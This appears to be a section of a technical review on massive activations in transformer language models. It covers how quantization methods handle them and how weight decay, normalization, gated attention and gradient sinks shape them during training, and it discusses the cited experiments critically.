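Many recent methods spread a large activation over all the channels before rounding it. They multiply the row of activations by a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are equal in size but vary in sign, and multiply the weights by its inverse so that the product stays the same. In LLaMA2-7B's down-projection, this turns the value of 1,510 into a contribution of about +14.4 or −14.4 to each of the 11,008 channels.

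Gim and colleagues found that rotation leaves most of a 4-bit grid unused when one value dominates the row. The rotated values form two clusters, one between about −15.6 and −13.1 and the other between 13.1 and 15.6, and most of the grid's 15 steps fall in the empty gap between them. Their method flips signs so that all the values land in one cluster, then shifts the grid to fit that cluster. This reduces the step size from about 2.1 to 0.17.

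When only one layer of Llama-3-8B is quantized, the model's predictions change most if that layer is the one where the spike first appears. Flipping the signs in that layer reduced the change by 61 percent overall and by 62 percent at tokens without a spike. Rounding errors at the first token therefore affect predictions throughout the text, as we would expect if later tokens keep attending to it. The effect of flipping the signs varies across fully quantized models. With the same type of grid, perplexity fell from 6.16 to 5.88 in Llama-3-70B, but only from 6.06 to 6.05 in LLaMA2-7B.

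Other methods protect the whole token, and *G²PTQ* (2026) describes two of them. IntactKV stores the first few tokens of a system prompt without loss. RotateKV finds the tokens with massive activations and keeps them at high precision in the model's cache of keys and values. Protecting a fixed opening takes little extra work because the causal mask keeps its keys and values the same in every text, so they can be computed once and reused.

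Newer number formats limit the damage by giving small groups of values their own scale. In NVFP4, a 4-bit format, each group has 16 values, so a spike can worsen the rounding of only 15 others. *ReQAT* (2026) found this scaling fine enough that NVFP4 does not need rotation, though the related MXFP4 format does. *OCGQuant* (2026) still treats large values as a problem in NVFP4 because they increase the error for the rest of their group, so it changes which channels share a scale.

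## How training and architecture produce or prevent it

Quantization methods work around super activations in models that are already trained. Several research groups have instead trained models from scratch with one part of the design changed, to find out what produces super activations and what a model loses without them.

### Growth, peak and decline

A model starts training with small random weights, and its massive activations develop over thousands of steps. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos followed this process in a 51-million-parameter model and in checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open research models (*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, 2026).

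Which channels carry the large values depends on the random seed used in training. In the small model, the largest value was in channel 207 with one seed and in channel 263 with another. Three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different seeds had no channel in common among their top three. The coordinates in Yu and colleagues' directory are therefore probably a matter of chance too. The channels are set early in training, though. In the main Pythia-410m run, the three channels that ended with the largest values held the top three ranks from about step 4,000 of 143,000.

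Between training steps 16,000 and 143,000, the top three channels' share of the sink token's squared length rose from 55 to 99 percent. These channels grew and then shrank slightly, while the ones ranked just below them gradually declined.

### What weight decay does

Weight decay is a standard training setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. McClendon and colleagues describe the growth of a massive activation as a contest between this shrinkage and the optimizer's push to enlarge the weights that write to its channel. If the activation's size $m$ is proportional to the size of those weights, their model amounts to

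$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \eta\left(\frac{c}{m} - \lambda m\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $c$ is a constant. Growth stops when the two terms are equal, which gives

$$m_{\text{peak}} = \sqrt{c/\lambda}$$

Cutting $\lambda$ to a quarter therefore doubles the peak. The form $c/m$ comes from fitting the peaks measured at different values of $\lambda$, so its match with them is not independent evidence. But the same equation implies that the value grows with the square root of time before decay starts to matter, and the measured weights did grow that way.

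Although the paper's subtitle refers to "weight-decay-driven growth", weight decay opposes growth in its equation, and at $\lambda = 0$ there is no limit. Consistent with this, the 51-million-parameter model showed no peak during the observed period when decay was off. The equation also fits an ablation by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who trained a seven-billion-parameter model without weight decay. Its largest activation reached 12,275, compared with 3,818 in the same model with a decay of 0.1. On this account, 12,275 is how far the value had grown when training ended.

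The decline after the peak is harder to explain. McClendon and colleagues continued training from a checkpoint near the peak, at a constant learning rate. The median activation kept rising without decay and fell by 11 percent with it. The massive activation levelled off rather than fell in the run with decay, so this test is better evidence about ordinary activations than about massive ones. Decay also doesn't simply shrink the relevant weights. In a run where the massive activation declined, the combined size of the weights that write to its channel rose from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2 for unknown reasons.

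A similar decline may have occurred in the larger model. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled the training text from 100 billion to 200 billion tokens, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848, although the model's predictions improved.

### Changing normalization and the feed-forward block

The same group used this model to test many designs. The baseline follows the Llama recipe, with 32 layers and 4,096 channels, and each variant changes one part. The paper gives the training budget as 100 billion tokens, but the settings in its appendix, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to 10 billion. The sink ratio in the table is the share of attention heads in which one token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30 percent of the attention on average.

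| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (pre-norm, SwiGLU) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of block outputs | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| GeLU feed-forward blocks | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Linear feed-forward blocks | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
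| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

**Normalizing the output.** In the baseline, one block can add thousands to a channel of the residual stream. An extra RMSNorm on the block's output limits each entry of that addition to 64, before the learned gain. With a gain of 1, building up a value of 3,818 would take at least 60 of the 64 blocks, each putting nearly its whole output into one channel. A value of 520 would take at least nine blocks. Large values are therefore still possible, but much harder to produce. Perplexity did not get worse, and about as many heads had sinks as before.

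**Normalizing only queries and keys** cuts the largest activation to 92. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that spikes serve mainly to influence queries and keys. But value vectors in this design are computed from the unnormalized residual stream, so a spike in the thousands would pass straight into them. Training may suppress spikes because of the damage they would do there, whatever purpose they usually serve.

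**DynamicTanh.** This function replaces RMSNorm with a calculation on each channel separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma\tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned. A value of 2,500 would shrink the other entries in its row under RMSNorm, but it does not here. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the tanh also turns 10 and 2,500 into almost the same number, so the larger value has little additional effect. The spikes therefore stay small, but the sink ratio rises to 61 percent. The heads that form these sinks must identify the first token by something other than a large spike.

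The older GeLU feed-forward block has two weight matrices and, unlike SwiGLU, does not multiply one projection by another. For large positive inputs, its output therefore grows in proportion to the input rather than to its square. It still produced an activation of 3,369, so the squaring in SwiGLU helps explain spikes in Llama models, but spikes can occur without it. Linear blocks and attention blocks amplify less in one step. Their largest values, 688 and 637, built up gradually as several layers added to the same channel.

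In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the gated design but replaced SiLU with a sigmoid in a model with two billion parameters. A sigmoid cannot exceed 1, so the change capped one of the two factors in the gated product. The largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 1,300, and the training loss rose by 0.011.

The size of the attention heads also affects spikes and sinks. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues shortened each head's keys from 128 entries to 8, the largest activation fell to 291 and the sink ratio to 4.1 percent. They argue that such short keys have too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from the others. However, perplexity rose to 11.3, meaning the model became worse at predicting text.

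Some of the remaining values, such as 520 and 153, may still count as massive. Both are above the usual threshold of 100, but the paper does not give the medians needed to check the definition's other condition. It also reports only one result for each design, so perplexity differences of 0.1 could be due to chance.

### Giving attention a bias or a gate

If a model uses the spike to give attention heads a constant key and value, then supplying those directly should make the spike unnecessary. Sun and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training GPT-2 models in which each head had an additional learned key $k'$ and value $v'$. Leaving out the causal mask, attention becomes

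$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\;\; k']}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}$$

Every token can attend to this extra pair, which does not depend on the text. Massive activations did not form in the small GPT-2 models tested, but this does not show whether the same would happen in a model the size of modern language models.

GPT-OSS, a much larger open model from OpenAI, has a learned sink built into its attention. Qiu and colleagues found neither attention sinks nor massive activations at its real tokens. This agrees with the GPT-2 experiment, but GPT-OSS differs from other models in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the learned sink.

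A gate offers a different solution. Because attention shares must sum to 1, a head with nothing useful to contribute can stay quiet only by attending to a token with a short value vector, such as a sink. Gated attention multiplies the output of attention by a learned factor, so the head can turn itself down directly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared several kinds of gate:

| What the gate depends on | One gate per | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
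|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current hidden state | Channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Current hidden state | Head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Current hidden state | Token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | Channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | Head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Nothing (fixed after training) | Token | 10.2 | 44.3% | 1,797 |
| Position | – | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
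| Token embedding | – | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |

Sinks nearly disappear only when the gate responds to the current hidden state and can act on heads or channels separately. A fixed gate cannot close for one token and open for the next. A single gate per token turns all the heads up or down together, so a sink is still useful for switching off an individual head. Fixed gates leave most sinks in place but still halve the largest activation, and the need to switch heads off does not explain that reduction.

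Gating reduced the peak less in the two-billion-parameter model that Qiu and colleagues trained, from about 6,000 to 2,800. They attribute the large values in gated models mainly to "residual sinks", channels whose values are large at nearly every token. These resemble the outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022. The size of the largest activation alone is not enough to tell residual sinks from massive activations. Adding a small gate after each RMSNorm lowered the peak to 430 and slightly improved the loss, from 1.957 to 1.951. Qwen3-Next, a released model with gated attention, has a peak of only 38.5.

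### Pressure from the gradients

Normalization removes most of a spike's size before later blocks use it, so a need for a constant key doesn't explain why training makes the spike so large. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) look for the reason in the backward pass, which computes how each activation affected the error.

The result of that calculation is a gradient for every activation. For the value vector $v_s$ of token $s$ in one attention head, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal L$ is

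$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

where $a_{ts}$ is the share of attention that token $t$ gives to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$. Attention weights thus carry values forward and gradients back. Suppose every token in a 2,048-token text gives half of its attention to the first token. The first token's weights in this sum then total about 1,024, while those of the other tokens average about 0.5.

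Gradients from different tokens partly cancel, so the real imbalance is smaller. Chen, Lin and Yao measured the gradient at the normalized input of attention in several models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. At the first token, it was typically 10 to 100 times as large as the average over the next 31 tokens. They call this concentration a gradient sink.

RMSNorm can weaken it. If $x$ is the row before normalization, $g_y$ the gradient after it and $\gamma_{\max}$ the largest learned gain in magnitude, then the gradient that passes back through the normalization obeys

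$$\lVert\nabla_x\mathcal L\rVert \le \frac{\gamma_{\max}}{\mathrm{rms}(x)}\,\lVert g_y\rVert$$

Chen, Lin and Yao propose that massive activations grow in response to the pressure from attention sinks and keep it from disturbing the rest of the network. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's row has a root mean square of about 46, so the upper limit on the gradient it receives through the block is about 90 times lower than for a row with a root mean square of 0.5. The gradient through the skip connection is unchanged.

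**The V-scale test.** If this is right, weakening the gradient in another way should make the spikes smaller without removing the sinks. V-scale does so by replacing each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

where $C$ is a learned positive number. Long value vectors stay almost the same, while short ones, and most of the gradient that passes back through them, shrink sharply. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so the change affects them most.

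In a model with 300 million parameters, V-scale cut the gradient imbalance at the first token from about 40 to 5.6. The first token's row became much shorter, but the attention sinks remained. The pattern was the same in a model with one billion parameters, where perplexity on WikiText was 22.83 with V-scale and 22.84 without it.

V-scale also changes the values that the model uses in the forward pass, and that change could have shrunk the spikes. To test this, the researchers trained another 300-million-parameter model that kept the baseline's forward pass and changed only the gradients. The spikes shrank by a similar amount, and substantial sinks remained. This is the best evidence for the gradient account.

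It still does not show that training enlarges spikes because they damp gradients. Training minimizes prediction error and does not separately reward small gradients. The altered gradients also change what the value matrices learn, which could affect the spikes in a different way.

McClendon and colleagues tested the prediction that a row's gradient is inversely related to its size in their 51-million-parameter model. They removed large channels one at a time and multiplied the remaining root mean square by the gradient, which should give a constant product if the prediction holds. The product was 0.94 after they removed the massive activation and between 0.89 and 0.95 for the other large channels. But removing the massive activation changed the root mean square by only about 5 percent. If the published products are relative to the intact model, a gradient that had not responded at all would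 have given about 0.95. The test covers too small a range to show whether the gradient responded to the change in size.

In a more informative experiment, they doubled the weights that write to the massive activation and resumed training. Within 300 steps, training removed 73 percent of the resulting excess in the row's root mean square. When they spread an equal increase over 16 channels, training removed 71 percent. This suggests that training regulates the size of the whole row, as the gradient account predicts, rather than the size of one special channel.

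One result from the seven-billion-parameter model points the other way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained some versions only on predictions far into a text:

| Positions that counted toward the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% | 42,365 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |
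| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% | 30,634 |

Sinks became much rarer, yet the largest activation grew as much as elevenfold. If pressure from sinks sets the size of that activation, weaker sinks should have made it smaller. However, the sink ratio covers only 64 tokens, and the training loss in these versions excluded predictions at all of those positions. The models may still have had strong sinks further into the text. Measuring attention beyond position 1,024 would show whether the gradient account fails here.

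### Artifact or function

Researchers disagree about whether super activations are a by-product of the architecture or do something the model needs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that they are a by-product, because several of the team's designs suppress them with no measurable loss in perplexity. This shows that a model can learn to work without super activations if it has a suitable design from the start. A model trained with the standard design can still depend on them, since zeroing them after training often ruins it.

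Qiu and colleagues trained the standard design with a cap on every entry in the residual stream. With a cap of 100, training broke down. With a cap of 1,000, training finished, but the loss jumped often and ended 0.006 higher than normal. When they added gated attention, the model could train even with a cap of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003. Large values therefore seem to be useful in the standard design, but a gate can mostly replace them. This is compatible with both camps' results.

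With DynamicTanh, Qiu and colleagues report a final loss of 2.216, compared with 1.964 for their baseline, or about 29 percent higher perplexity. This is harder to reconcile with the results for the seven-billion-parameter model, which performed no worse after the same change.

The learning rate is a likely reason. The two-billion-parameter model with DynamicTanh trained successfully only at a peak rate of 0.0005, while its baseline used 0.0043. In the larger model, both versions used 0.0003. DynamicTanh may be stable enough to match RMSNorm at that low rate, and RMSNorm may do better only at higher rates. Training the two-billion-parameter baseline at 0.0005 would show how much of the gap comes from the learning rate.

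**A separate stream for the answer.** Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested a different version of the artifact view. The residual stream serves both as a workspace for intermediate results and as the place where the model stores its answer. Massive activations might be a makeshift solution to this conflict. Vemula's design, Ledger Residuals, gives each job its own stream. Blocks can write to and erase from a working stream $D$, while a protected stream $C$ only accumulates additions:

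$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\, P(D_\ell)$$

The gate $c_\ell$ controls how much to add, and $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from $C$ alone. Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters and measured the most prominent channel in each stream. These are the results for the larger size:

| Stream | Size relative to the median channel | Size at the start token relative to all tokens | Share of layers where the channel is largest |
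|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 | 92% |
| Standard model with normalized queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 | 50% |
| Ledger, protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 | 58% |
| Ledger, protected stream with stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 | 96% |
| Ledger, working stream | 17.8 | 2.63 | 50% |

An outlier also appeared in the protected stream, smaller than in the standard model but more concentrated on the start token. A penalty that pushed the model to write to the protected stream less often concentrated the outlier there even more. Vemula concludes that the model recreates the outlier in whichever stream it uses to produce its output, and that the outlier therefore probably serves a function.

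This conclusion is hard to establish because the protected stream $C$ receives its content from the working stream $D$. The map $P$ starts out as an exact copy, so a large value in one channel of $D$ will tend to enter the same channel of $C$. The outlier was in channel 22 in both streams, as copying would produce, so the model may not have rebuilt the outlier at all.

The outliers are also much weaker than the massive activations in larger models. If a channel held 2,500 at the first token and 0.5 at the other 511 tokens of a text, its size at the first token would be about 460 times its average. The highest ratio in Vemula's table is 4.69. The standard model's ratio is 1.01, so its most prominent channel is about as large at the first token as elsewhere and looks more like an outlier feature than a massive activation. Vemula's larger models had a worse perplexity than the smaller ones,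 about 56 compared with 41, so they are weak evidence that the result holds as models grow.

Ledger Residuals can show that a separate answer stream is not enough to prevent outliers. Its design still normalizes the input to every block and forces attention shares to sum to 1, so it does not test whether these two features cause outliers. The other experiments made outliers shrink when they replaced or bypassed these features.
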